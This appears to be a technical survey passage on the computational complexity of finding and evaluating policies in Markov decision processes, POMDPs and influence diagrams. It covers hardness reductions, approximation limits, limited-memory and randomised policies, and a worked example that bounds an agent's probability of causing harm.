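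For agents that act over many steps, the number of variables in the state matters more than the number of steps. Unrolling a model with m binary state variables over H steps gives a network with H copies of each variable. Grouping the variables of each two neighbouring steps keeps the treewidth to roughly 2m, however large H is. But the explicit chain has only 2^m states, so this decomposition saves nothing over solving the chain directly. Decomposition saves work when the variables within a step also depend on each other only loosely.

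### Long horizons and long policies

In *Complexity of Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (2000), Mundhenk, Goldsmith, Lusena and Allender classify the complexity of evaluating a given policy and of deciding whether a good one exists. For explicit models, evaluation is complete for PL, the logarithmic-memory version of PP, which lies inside P. For compact models, it is PP-complete if the horizon is polynomial in the length of the description. Unrolling the model then gives a network of manageable size. For instance, thirty state variables over 50 steps make 1,500 copies. If the horizon may be as long as the number of states, evaluation becomes PSPACE-complete, and the same thirty variables would need some 32 billion copies.

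Whether a good enough policy exists depends on how much the agent sees and remembers. For short horizons, the classification of compact models includes the following cases.

| Agent | Does a good enough policy exist? |
|---|---|
| Observes nothing and follows a fixed list of actions | NP^PP-complete |
| Observes part of the state and remembers everything | PSPACE-complete |
| Observes part of the state and remembers nothing | NEXP-complete |

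NEXP is the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates of exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. It contains PSPACE, so the forgetful agent's problem is the harder one, as far as is currently known.

A short game based on a logical formula shows why. The formula has exponentially many variables and clauses but is described by a small program, and a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three entries is true. The environment picks a clause at random and asks the agent for the values of its three variables, one at a time. The agent sees only the name of the current variable and wins if its answers satisfy the clause. A memoryless agent that never loses must have an answer for each variable that works in every clause, so it exists only if the formula is satisfiable. An agent with memory could give the same variable different values in different clauses.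 Its best move depends only on the history so far, and an algorithm can explore the histories one by one using little memory.

Polynomial memory may be enough to find out that a good policy exists but not enough to write the policy down. *Reasoning with Contextual Knowledge and Influence Diagrams* (Acar and Peñaloza, 2020) makes this point about influence diagrams in which the agent never forgets. The threshold question is PSPACE-complete for these diagrams. But Claude Shannon proved that some yes/no functions of n inputs need circuits larger than 2ⁿ/(2n), which is nearly 14 billion for 40 inputs, and the best decision rule may be such a function.

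### Searching for a policy worth more than q

Fox and colleagues keep policies short by assuming that each variable has few parents. This also limits memory, because an agent with perfect recall must have all its earlier decisions and observations among the parents of its latest decision. An agent that makes many decisions therefore has to forget some of what it did or observed. Their central problem is to decide, given a diagram, one agent, the policies of all the others and a number q, whether that agent has a policy with an expected utility above q. They also consider whether given policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

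| Restriction on the diagram | Is some policy worth more than q? | Are the given policies a Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Few parents per variable | NP^PP-complete | coNP^PP-complete |
| Also bounded treewidth | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Bounded number of decisions for the agent, with bounded inputs | PP-complete | not classified |

The problem is in NP^PP because an algorithm can guess an action for every row of every decision rule and then check the result. The guess is short; for example, twenty decisions with two yes/no inputs each have only 80 rows in total. Inserting the guessed rules gives a Bayesian network, and a PP oracle decides whether the expected utility exceeds q. If the treewidth is bounded, ordinary inference can replace the oracle, so the problem is in NP.

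The hardness proof reduces from E-MAJSAT, introduced by Littman and colleagues, in which the agent sets the first k variables of a formula and chance sets the rest. The network is the same as in the majority proof, except that the first k variables become decisions without parents. The utility is 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. For example, take the formula (x or y₁) and (y₁ or y₂), where the agent sets x. If x is true, the formula holds whenever y₁ or y₂ is true, which has probability 3/4. If x is false, it holds only when y₁ is true, which has probability 1/2. With q = 1/2, the answer is yes, and x = true is the certificate.

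The last row of the table covers agents with few choices. Three yes/no decisions with two yes/no inputs each allow 16³ = 4,096 deterministic policies, no matter how large the rest of the network is. Trying them all multiplies the work by a constant, so the remaining difficulty is inference. The problem becomes polynomial only if the treewidth is also bounded.

The equilibrium question is in coNP^PP because a claimed equilibrium can be refuted by guessing an agent and a better policy for it, then checking the improvement with the oracle. It is coNP^PP-hard even with a single agent, for whom an equilibrium is an optimal policy. Deciding whether every policy of one agent satisfies an upper bound is also coNP^PP-complete, because it is the complement of deciding whether some policy violates the bound. The equilibrium question remains coNP-hard even in diagrams without chance variables, where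 inference involves no counting.

One can also use an algorithm for the threshold question to find an optimal policy. Fox and colleagues show that binary search on q finds the best achievable value. One can then fix the agent's decisions one at a time, choosing for each a rule that still allows this value. The number of queries is polynomial if each decision has a bounded number of inputs.

### Agents that reuse one decision rule

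Guessing a table of actions is enough only if some best policy is deterministic. Fox and colleagues prove that such a policy exists when each decision has its own rule. With all other rules fixed, the expected utility is linear in the probabilities of any one rule, so moving all the probability to the best action never lowers the expected utility. Repeating this step for each decision gives a deterministic policy that is at least as good as the original.

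The argument fails when two decisions share a rule. Suppose an agent decides twice, cannot tell the two occasions apart, and earns 1 only if it chooses a first and b second. If it chooses a with probability p each time, it earns p(1 − p) on average. It therefore earns 0 under either deterministic policy, but 0.25 on average if it tosses a fair coin each time. Fox and colleagues call such an agent absent-minded, after a puzzle about a driver who cannot tell two motorway exits apart. They note that an agent with a memoryless policy in a multi-step process is absent-minded, since it applies one rule at every step. An agent with a blind policy is also absent-minded.

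The proof of membership in NP^PP is incomplete for these policies. Fox and colleagues only sketch how an oracle would check a guessed policy, and the appendix proves the result on randomisation but not membership. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, repeats the sketch. Neither version bounds the number of digits that the guessed probabilities need. Because the payoff must be strictly above q and changes continuously with the probabilities, any successful policy can be rounded slightly and still succeed. If the best payoff is only just above q, however, the rounded probabilities may need exponentially many digits, which would make the certificate too long.

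Requiring shared rules to be deterministic, or limiting their probabilities to a fixed precision such as six decimal places, makes the certificate short again. The hardness result holds without either restriction, because the decisions in the E-MAJSAT construction do not share rules. With freely randomised shared rules, the problem is therefore NP^PP-hard, but the sketch does not show that it is in NP^PP. It may not be, since finding exact optima in closely related games is ∃R-complete, and nobody has shown that ∃R lies inside NP^PP.

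### Hard search in simple networks

Influence diagrams that let the agent forget are called limited-memory influence diagrams. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Khaled, Hansen and Yuan, 2013) illustrates them with a robot in a maze. At each stage the robot reads four wall sensors, then moves in one of four directions or stays put. Several places in the maze produce the same readings, so remembering earlier readings helps the robot work out where it is. But a rule for the third move that uses the full history needs a table with 16³ × 5² = 102,400 rows. Forgetting the earlier readings but not the earlier moves reduces this to 400, and using only the current readings reduces it to 16.

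Finding the best policy can be hard even when the tables are small. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) proves that the threshold question is NP-complete even when the treewidth is 2, each variable has at most three values, and the graph has no cycles even if the arrows' directions are ignored. The proof reduces from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

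One of their examples shows how simple such a diagram can look. n people, each in a separate room, choose in turn whether to add a ball to an urn or remove one, without knowing its contents or the others' choices. The urn holds zero, one or two balls, and the players want it to end up empty. For any fixed list of choices, inference only has to pass three probabilities from each step to the next. The difficulty comes from the 2ⁿ possible lists. The hard cases have the same graph with different numbers in the tables.

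The search would be easy if the urn could only be empty or full. The probability that it is full would then be enough to describe the situation after each choice. The final payoff would depend linearly on that probability, so we would only need to keep the choices that make it largest and smallest. With a third value, the situation is a point in a triangle, and a set of such points can have many corners, any of which might turn out best after the remaining steps.

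In practice, algorithms can discard many partial policies early. The exact method of Mauá and colleagues drops a partial policy as soon as another is at least as good whatever happens next. It solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ policies, and was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method based on integer programming. Khaled and colleagues get upper bounds by giving the agent more information than it has. In the maze, they let the robot know its coordinates, which makes the problem much easier. If a robot that knows its position can't reach the threshold, neither can one that sees only walls, so the bound can sometimes answer a threshold question by itself.

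Approximation is another option, but only if variables also have a bounded number of values. Mauá and colleagues showed in 2012 that this case has a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, which finds a policy whose value is within any chosen relative error ε of the best, in time polynomial in the size of the diagram and 1/ε. Their earlier paper shows that without a bound on the number of values, no efficient algorithm is likely to guarantee a policy whose value is within any fixed factor of the best, even at small treewidth.

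An approximation scheme may not settle whether any policy meets a threshold slightly above the value of the policy it returns. Suppose the scheme guarantees at least 99% of the best value and returns a policy worth 0.94. The best value is then between 0.94 and 0.94/0.99, or about 0.9495, so no policy meets a threshold of 0.95, but one might meet 0.945. The problem is worse when the threshold is a small probability of harm. If the value is the probability of avoiding harm and the scheme returns a policy worth 0.994, the best policy could cause harm with any probability from 0 to 0.006. Deciding whether some policy keeps that probability below 0.001 would require a much smaller ε and correspondingly more time.

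### Translating between inference and model checking

Once the policy is fixed, a Bayesian network and a Markov chain describe the same random process, so tools for one can serve the other. Salmani and Katoen, in *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking* (2020), translate networks into chains that reveal one variable at a time. In the three-variable example, such a chain would reveal R, then A, then H, and the probability of harm would be the probability of reaching a state with H = yes. The chain needs to store a value only while later variables still depend on it, so its size depends on the order of the variables. They built their prototype on Storm and found that its decision diagrams, which store repeated parts of a table only once, handled large benchmark networks well.

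Holtzen, Junges and colleagues used the opposite reduction, from model checking to probabilistic inference, in *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (2021). Their tool Rubicon translates PRISM models into programs for the inference tool Dice. Model checkers usually move forward one step at a time and keep a probability for every state. Dice instead builds a compressed representation of all the paths up to the horizon. On selected benchmarks, Rubicon handled larger models than existing probabilistic model checkers did.

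Which method is more efficient depends on the shape of the problem, such as how many components it has relative to the number of steps. For example, the task might be to find the probability that 20 independent services, each of which can fail and recover, are all down at once at some point in the next 10 steps. A step-by-step method without compression keeps probabilities for 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of service states. An inference method can instead add one service at a time, recording for each of the 10 steps whether all the services considered so far are down, which gives only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Over 100 steps, the step-by-step method is more efficient, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns but still only about a million combinations of service states.

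Processes without a horizon have no finite unrolled network, so inference has to cut them off after some number of steps. In the original direct/review example with p = 0.5, the task is still open after 10 steps with probability 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, so stopping there changes the harm probability of 0.0625 by at most that much. But in the slow chain from the previous section, about 14% of the probability would still be undecided after ten million steps.

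## Deterministic policies with limited memory or observation

Finding a good policy can be hard even when the model lists every state, because of what the agent cannot see or remember. The problem is easier when the agent sees the whole state.

### Full observation

A deterministic memoryless policy can maximise a single discounted reward in an MDP because what can happen after the agent reaches a state depends only on that state. The best action on the first visit to a state is therefore best on every visit, and choosing it doesn't restrict the agent's choices in other states. With a finite horizon, the best action may also depend on the number of steps left, and dynamic programming finds it by working backwards from the last step.

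Without a horizon, linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time. The program has one unknown v_s for each state and minimises their sum subject to

v_s ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · v_{s′} for every state s and action a.

Any numbers that meet these constraints are upper bounds on the values of all policies. The smallest such numbers are the optimal values. At these values, an action is optimal in a state if its constraint holds with equality. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 in the direct/review example and γ = 0.9. The value v of the working state must satisfy v ≥ 0.9 for "direct" and v ≥ 0.6 + 0.36v for "review". The second constraint requires v ≥ 0.9375, so the agent should review, and some policy meets a threshold of 0.93. With γ = 0.8, later rewards count for less, so reviewing is worth only about 0.88 and the agent should act directly.

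Many solvers instead use policy improvement, which evaluates a policy, switches to actions that look better under the resulting values, and repeats. Melekopoglou and Condon proved that four natural variants take exponential time in the worst case (*On the Complexity of the Policy Improvement Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*). Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argued that polynomial-time solvability had not yet produced practical algorithms for large problems (*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, 1995).

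### A reduction from 3SAT

Under partial observation, choices in different states are no longer independent, because a memoryless policy must treat all states that share an observation alike.

Michael Littman proved in 1994 that deciding whether a deterministic memoryless policy can meet a threshold in a POMDP is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the policy is a table with one action per observation, and evaluating it takes polynomial time. Hardness proofs usually reduce from 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses each contain three literals. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is true if at least one of its literals is true.

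*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives a reduction like the clause game of the previous section, but with the formula written out in full. For m clauses, each with three distinct variables, the POMDP works as follows.

1. From the starting state, the environment moves to one of the m clauses, each with probability 1/m.
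2. Each clause has three states, one per entry. In each state the agent sees only the name of the variable and answers "true" or "false".
3. If the answer makes the entry true, the game ends and pays 1. Otherwise it moves to the clause's next entry. If all three answers fail, the game ends and pays nothing.

The model has 3m + 3 states, so writing it down takes polynomial time. A deterministic memoryless policy assigns each variable the same value wherever it appears, so the policy is a truth assignment. Its expected payoff is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies.

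The formula (x₁ or not x₂ or x₄) and (x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄) produces nine states. An agent that always answers "false" wins on the second question in either clause, so its policy is worth 1. If it switches to "true" for x₂ alone, it loses whenever the first clause comes up, and the policy is worth 0.5. In general, some policy is worth at least 1 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. If it is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least one of the m clauses, so no policy is worth more than 1 − 1/m.

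The problem remains NP-complete if the agent can count steps but observes nothing. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) uses a version in which the environment again draws a clause at random, and the agent's next n actions set the variables x₁ to xₙ in order. The agent never learns which clause was drawn, so it must use the same assignment for all of them.

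### What one bit of memory changes

A policy with a small amount of memory can beat the 3SAT game. For example, a formula can have eight clauses over a, b and c, one for each combination of signs, from (a or b or c) to (not a or not b or not c). Every assignment violates exactly one clause, so every deterministic memoryless policy is worth 7/8.

Now suppose the clauses are grouped into four pairs of opposites, and the game presents each pair's variables in a different order: a-b-c, a-c-b, b-a-c or b-c-a. An agent with memory answers "true" to the first variable. If the game continues, the first two variables identify the pair and the failure of "true" identifies the clause within it, so the agent knows which second answer wins. This policy has value 1 although the formula is unsatisfiable. Two memory states are enough if the pairs and orders are matched suitably.

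Lusena and colleagues argue that hardness for memoryless policies extends to controllers with memory because such controllers can imitate memoryless policies. This argument works if the amount of memory is part of the input, since one memory state is then a special case. It is not enough for a fixed number k of memory states, because controllers with k states may win games that no memoryless policy can win.

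One can repair the reduction by making the agent use all its memory on another task. The environment shows the agent one of k symbols at random at the start, then asks for the symbol again before and after every question about a variable, and a wrong reply loses the game. A deterministic controller that always wins needs all k memory states to tell the symbols apart, so it has none left to record which variables it has seen. For any one symbol, its answers therefore form a single truth assignment that satisfies every clause. Finding a good controller with k memory states is thus NP-hard for every fixed k. It is also in NP, because each pair of an observation and a memory state can be treated as a single observation in a larger model.

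### Approximation

In the 3SAT game, the best policy has value 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/m otherwise, where m is the number of clauses. With a thousand clauses, the difference may be only 0.001, so an approximate answer could fail to distinguish the two cases. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a policy with value at least 7/8 always exists and is easy to find.

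Playing the game repeatedly widens the gap. Chain m² copies together, so that a win leads to the start of the next copy, a loss ends everything, and only the last win pays 1. A memoryless policy uses the same assignment in every copy. If the formula is satisfiable, the best policy is still worth 1. If not, the best policy is worth at most

(1 − 1/m)^(m²) ≤ e^(−m).

For the eight-clause formula, the chain has 64 copies and about 1,600 states, and every memoryless policy is worth 0.875⁶⁴, or about 0.0002. A polynomial-time algorithm could therefore decide 3SAT, which would prove P = NP, if it always found a policy worth at least half the optimum or always estimated the best probability of success to within 0.4. If losing counts as harm, the lowest achievable probability of harm is either 0 or almost 1 for large m, and determining which of the two it is is as hard as satisfiability.

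Lusena and colleagues apply this chain to the version in which the agent sees nothing and counts steps. For memoryless policies they use a simpler game that presents all the clauses in a fixed order and ends at the first failure, so every policy is certain either to win or to lose. To rule out an algorithm that guarantees a tenth of the best value, they would set the reward for winning at 20 and the reward for losing at 1. If the formula is satisfiable, the algorithm must return a policy worth at least 2, which only a satisfying assignment can achieve. An agent that counts steps could win this game without a satisfying assignment, because the step number would help it to tell the clauses apart.

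Even finding a memoryless policy at least as good as the average one is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP. In the fixed-order game, failed assignments all earn the same low reward, so if the formula is satisfiable, only satisfying assignments reach the average. A fixed additive error is no easier to guarantee when rewards are unbounded, because multiplying all the rewards by a large number makes any fixed error negligible. However, Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many instances.

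### Remembering everything

Deciding whether an agent that remembers its whole history can meet a payoff threshold over a polynomial horizon is PSPACE-hard, because games against chance are a special case. In such a game, the agent sets x₁, a coin toss sets x₂, the agent sees the result and sets x₃, and so on. The problem is to decide whether the agent can make a given formula true with probability above one half.

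An explicit model cannot have a separate state for each of the exponentially many assignments, so it must check the formula without storing the agent's choices. In Lusena and colleagues' construction, each round has three stages.

1. The environment secretly picks one variable and a value for it at random.
2. The agent and chance set all the variables in turn, in full view of the agent. If the secret variable gets the other value, the round ends without a reward.
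3. The model goes through the formula clause by clause and asks the agent to repeat the values. A wrong answer about the secret variable bars the agent from all later rounds. If the agent gets through and its answers satisfy the formula, it earns a reward.

An agent that misreports a value does not know which variable the environment is checking, so with n variables, a lie in the third stage ends the game with probability at least 1/n. Over enough rounds, the rewards the agent risks outweigh anything it could gain by lying. The construction starts from formulas that the agent can satisfy either almost always or almost never, so even a rough estimate of the best payoff would be enough to distinguish the two cases. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximates this payoff to within any constant factor therefore exists only if P = PSPACE.

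Some special cases are easier. Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko showed in 1996 that if only a bounded number of states share each observation and the payoff is the probability of reaching a goal, an efficient algorithm can come within any fixed additive error of the optimum.

Without a horizon, the threshold question is undecidable for every common kind of payoff. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves this for discounted, total and average rewards, and for agents that must avoid certain states.

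No algorithm can approximate undiscounted payoffs in general, but discounting makes approximation possible because later rewards contribute little. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first 100 steps adds at most 0.9¹⁰⁰/0.1, or about 0.0003. An algorithm can approximate the best value to within that error by solving the 100-step problem, and can make the error as small as desired by using a longer horizon. It can therefore determine whether the best value meets a threshold if the two differ, but it may never halt if they are equal.

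Requiring the agent's memory to be finite makes the problem decidable only if the memory's size is also limited. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, point out that the earlier undecidability proofs still apply when controllers must be finite but can be any size. An algorithm could try all deterministic controllers with one memory state, then all those with two, and so on. It would eventually find a controller that exceeds the threshold if one existed, but otherwise it would run forever.

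### Agents that observe separately

The problem also becomes harder when two agents share a goal but each sees only part of the situation. Bernstein and colleagues proved that deciding whether two such agents can reach a given expected payoff is NEXP-complete, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Since P and NEXP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P = NP. The result holds even if the two observations together always reveal the state, in which case a single agent with both observations would face an ordinary MDP.

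The proof uses a tiling problem, where the task is to cover an n × n board with tiles of given types so that neighbouring tiles are compatible. The input gives n in binary, so a short input can describe a huge board. In the game, each agent privately receives a random location, one bit at a time, and names a tile for it. The agents then repeat their locations, which lets the model compute whether the two squares are identical or adjacent and whether the tiles fit. To keep the number of states small, the model stores only one bit of each location. Neither agent knows which of its own bits the model will check, so an agent that misreports its location risks a penalty.

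The agents can avoid every penalty only if they have agreed on a valid tiling in advance. Neither knows which square the other has received, so each must have a tile ready for every square. On a 1,024 × 1,024 board, the game lasts 44 steps, but the agents' plan must cover more than a million squares.

### Reaching a goal with probability one

A threshold of exactly 1 is easier to check in several of these cases, because the sizes of the probabilities matter less. If a randomised memoryless policy reaches a goal with probability 1, so does a policy that chooses with equal probability among the actions the original uses for each observation. To show that a suitable policy exists, it is therefore enough to list these actions and check, with a polynomial-time graph search, that the agent can still get to the goal from every state it might enter. The answer depends on which transitions are possible,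 but, as Chatterjee and colleagues note, errors in the model's transition probabilities do not otherwise change it.

The 3SAT game shows that the problem is still NP-hard, even for randomised policies. No variable comes up twice in one play, so randomising each answer has the same effect as drawing a whole assignment at random at the start. If every assignment violates a clause, each assignment's expected payoff is at most 1 − 1/m, and so is the average over assignments.

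A related question is whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to probability 1. Asadi and colleagues call this limit-sure reachability, and reaching the goal with probability exactly 1 almost-sure reachability. They separate the two with an example in which the agent sees nothing and can "wait" or "commit". Committing in the first state leads to a trap, and committing in the second reaches the goal. Suppose that waiting moves the agent from the first state to the second with probability 1/2, and that it then stays there until it commits. If it commits with probability ε at every step, it succeeds with probability

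(1 − ε)/(1 + ε),

which is about 0.98 for ε = 0.01 and 0.998 for ε = 0.001. No choice of ε gives exactly 1, and with ε = 0 the agent waits for ever and never succeeds. For deterministic controllers of a fixed size the two questions coincide, because there are only finitely many such controllers and one of them achieves the best probability.

The table compares these questions for agents with fixed and with unlimited memory.

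| Can the agent reach the goal with probability … | Fixed memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 1? | NP-complete | EXP-complete |
| arbitrarily close to 1? | NP-complete | undecidable |
| at least a given number below 1? | NP-complete for deterministic policies, ∃R-complete for randomised ones | undecidable |

Asadi and colleagues proved the result for limit-sure reachability with fixed memory, and their proof covers randomised policies. No single policy can serve as the certificate, since the agent may need a different one for each level of reliability. Their certificate instead gives every action a rank, and the agent plays actions of rank k with probability proportional to εᵏ. In the example, "wait" has rank 0 and "commit" has rank 1. This short list of ranks describes a family of policies, one for each ε.

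The proof must show that ranks are always enough. Policies that approach probability 1 may have complicated action probabilities, but where the process ends up in the limit depends only on how fast each probability shrinks. A system of linear inequalities on the ranks describes these relative speeds, and it has a whole-number solution short enough to write down.

To check a certificate, an algorithm works out how the process behaves as ε shrinks to zero. It groups states that the process keeps circulating among before it leaves, then calculates where each group leads. With |S| states there are at most 2|S| − 1 groups. The algorithm accepts if every group that the agent can reach, apart from the goal, has a way out. In the example, the agent leaves the first state by waiting, since committing is too rare to matter. In the second state waiting changes nothing, so the agent eventually commits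 and reaches the goal, even though committing is rare. If both actions had rank 0, the agent could also fall into the trap, and the algorithm would reject.

The result extends to controllers whose number of memory states is polynomial in the size of the model, because the certificate can include the rule for updating the memory. But the result does not limit how long the agent takes. With ε = 0.001, the agent in the example fails with probability about 0.002 and waits in the second state for 1,000 steps on average before it commits. Halving the probability of failure doubles the wait. A deterministic controller with ten memory states can achieve the same reliability in ten steps by waiting nine times and then committing.

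## Randomised policies with limited memory

In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver, who is going home at night on a route with two exits that look identical. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0, and the second leads home and is worth 4. Missing both means a night in a motel, which is worth 1. The driver cannot remember whether they have already passed an exit, so they must use the same rule at both.

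A deterministic driver either always exits, which is worth 0, or never does, which is worth 1. A driver who exits with probability e each time gets home with probability (1 − e)e and reaches the motel with probability (1 − e)². The expected payoff is

4e(1 − e) + (1 − e)² = 1 + 2e − 3e²,

which is highest at e = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. If the threshold is 1.3, the policies that meet it are exactly those with e between (2 − √0.4)/6 and (2 + √0.4)/6, or about 0.228 and 0.439. Both ends are irrational, but simple fractions such as 1/3 lie between them, so this yes answer has a short certificate. In other problems every successful policy is irrational, and then no one can write a certificate of the usual kind.

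### When randomising helps

If no run uses the same rule twice, some deterministic policy is optimal. Fox and colleagues showed this for influence diagrams, and *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) gives the same result for one-player games.

Randomising can raise a single expected payoff only if the agent uses some rule more than once in a run and that rule covers several states. In the direct/review example, the agent applies one rule repeatedly but always in the same state, so its payoff is a ratio of two linear functions of p, which has no peak between p = 0 and p = 1. The driver's rule meets both conditions, but with one bit of memory, or a sign at the second exit, the driver could earn 4 without randomising.

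Software can face the same situation as the driver. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recommends content on many people's phones and cannot exchange data with them during the day. If its rule is deterministic, every user in the same situation sees the same content, and the operator learns little about the alternatives. The paper also mentions a driving assistant that takes over after a human error but, for privacy reasons, is not allowed to store information about how well that person drives.

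### Blind policies and independent sets

Vlassis and colleagues give two proofs that blind policies are hard to optimise. Both use an MDP with discounted costs, in which the agent draws every action from the same distribution π. The cost at step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the weights add up to 1.

The first proof reduces from the independent set problem, which asks whether a graph has an independent set of at least j nodes. An independent set is a set of nodes, no two of which are neighbours. The problem is NP-complete even if every node has exactly three neighbours. In the MDP, each of the graph's n nodes has its own state and its own action. Action a always moves the agent to state a, so the state records the agent's previous action. The agent receives a reward of −1/γ whenever it chooses the same node as in its previous action or a neighbour of that node.

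An agent that sees the state can avoid this cost by always choosing a node that is neither, provided the graph has more than four nodes. A blind agent cannot, because its successive actions are independent draws from π. Let q(π) be the probability that two such draws give the same node or two neighbours. The starting node is random, and every action matches or neighbours exactly four nodes, so the first step costs the same under every policy. The total is

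J(π) = 4(1 − γ)/(γn) + q(π).

By a 1965 theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the smallest possible q(π) is 1/α, where α is the size of the largest independent set. To see why, suppose π gives positive probability to two neighbours. Shifting probability from one to the other changes q linearly, because the squared terms cancel, so shifting in at least one direction does not increase q. The agent can keep shifting in that direction until one of the two nodes has probability zero. Repeating this for every such pair leaves positive probability only on an independent set. The agent then incurs a penalty only when it picks the same node twice, and the chance of this is lowest when the remaining nodes have equal probabilities.

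For example, a graph might have six nodes in two groups of three, with each node joined to all three in the other group. With γ = 0.5, the fixed part of the cost is 2/3. The total cost is 1.67 for always choosing the same node, 1.33 for choosing equally among all six, and 1 for choosing equally within one group. A blind policy with a cost of at most 1 exists because the graph has an independent set of three nodes. In general, some blind policy has a cost of at most 1/j + 4(1 − γ)/(γn) if and only if the graph has an independent set of at least j nodes, so the threshold question is NP-hard.

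### Sums of square roots

The second proof starts from the problem of deciding whether √c₁ + … + √cₙ is at most d, given whole numbers c₁, …, cₙ and d. A calculator is enough for most instances, but the sum can be very close to d without being equal to it, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell the difference. Garey, Graham and Johnson drew attention to this difficulty in 1976. The problem may well be in P, but Gimbert and colleagues described it in 2020 as not known to be in NP.

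In the corresponding MDP, the agent starts in one of n states at random and pays cᵢ for every step it spends in state i. Only action i gets it out of state i, after which it pays nothing more. A blind agent has to divide its probability among the n ways out. With ε = γ/(1 − γ), its cost is

J(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ/(1 + επᵢ).

Giving more probability to one state's exit shortens the stay in that state and lengthens the stay in the others. The cost is lowest when 1 + επᵢ is proportional to √cᵢ, and it then equals (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)²/(n(n + ε)). Vlassis and colleagues choose γ so that n + ε = n(c₁ + … + cₙ), which makes the best probabilities all positive. Some blind policy then has cost at most d²/(n(n + ε)) if and only if the square roots sum to at most d.

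For the numbers 2 and 3, this gives ε = 8 and γ = 8/9. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin has a cost of 0.5. The best policy chooses the first action with probability about 0.437 and has a cost of (√2 + √3)²/20, or about 0.49495. Some policy has a cost of at most 0.45 exactly when √2 + √3 is at most 3. This is false, so no policy meets that threshold.

A proof that the blind-policy question is in NP would also put the comparison of sums of square roots in NP, settling a problem open for decades. This explains why the usual proof of membership fails, though it doesn't show that the question lies outside NP. The usual proof guesses a policy and evaluates it, but here the policy may need too many digits. Vlassis and colleagues placed the problem in PSPACE by writing it as a system of polynomial inequalities.

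They also found an easy special case, in which every action is as likely to move the agent from s to s′ as from s′ to s, and the reward in each state is proportional to the probability of starting there. The payoff is then a convex function of π, meaning that a mixture of two policies never earns more than the corresponding average of their payoffs. Some deterministic blind policy is therefore optimal, and the agent can find it by evaluating all k actions, which takes about kn³ operations. This case arises, for example, when an agent always starts at the same place, earns a reward for each step it spends there, and moves through a network in which every route is equally likely in both directions under every action.

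### From a POMDP to a parametric Markov chain

A memoryless policy has separate action probabilities for each observation, and treating these as unknowns turns the model into a parametric Markov chain. In the direct/review example, this applies when the agent cannot see how risky a task is. As in the one-step variant, 20% of tasks are risky, and acting directly causes harm with probability 0.3 on risky tasks and 0.05 on routine ones. A review now completes a risky task with probability 0.2 and a routine one with probability 0.7, which averages to the 0.6 of the original example. Because the agent cannot tell the two kinds of task apart, a memoryless policy is again a single probability p of acting directly.

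| State | Harm | Success | Task still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky task | 0.3p | 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) | 0.8(1 − p) |
| Routine task | 0.05p | 0.95p + 0.7(1 − p) | 0.3(1 − p) |

Solving one linear equation for each row and averaging over the two kinds of task gives

h(p) = 0.06p/(0.2 + 0.8p) + 0.04p/(0.7 + 0.3p).

An agent that tosses a fair coin now causes harm with probability about 0.0735, compared with 0.0625 when all tasks were alike. The probability is higher because the tasks that remain open after a review are disproportionately risky, and the agent keeps tossing its coin on them. The condition h(p) ≤ 0.05 simplifies to 38p² + 19p ≤ 7, so p can be at most (5√57 − 19)/76, or about 0.247, down from 0.375 in the original example.

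The same method works for any POMDP. With k actions, each observation needs k − 1 unknowns, since the probabilities add up to 1. If a finite-memory controller has a set Q of memory states, it needs |Q||Z|(k − 1) unknowns for its actions and up to |Q||Z|k(|Q| − 1) more for its memory updates. Five memory states, 20 observations and three actions make 1,400 unknowns. For two memory states in the example above, the formula gives six, of which two are irrelevant because acting directly ends the task. If the agent always switches to its second memory state after an inconclusive first review and stays there, only the two action probabilities remain, and

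h(p₁, p₂) = 0.1p₁ + (1 − p₁)(0.048p₂/(0.2 + 0.8p₂) + 0.012p₂/(0.7 + 0.3p₂)).

Sebastian Junges and colleagues proved in 2018 that finding a fixed-size controller for a POMDP is equivalent to finding values for the unknowns in a parametric Markov chain. Translating a chain into a POMDP is simple when every transition probability is either a constant or has the form x or 1 − x for some unknown x. All states that use the same unknown get the same observation, and the agent's two actions in those states correspond to the two branches.

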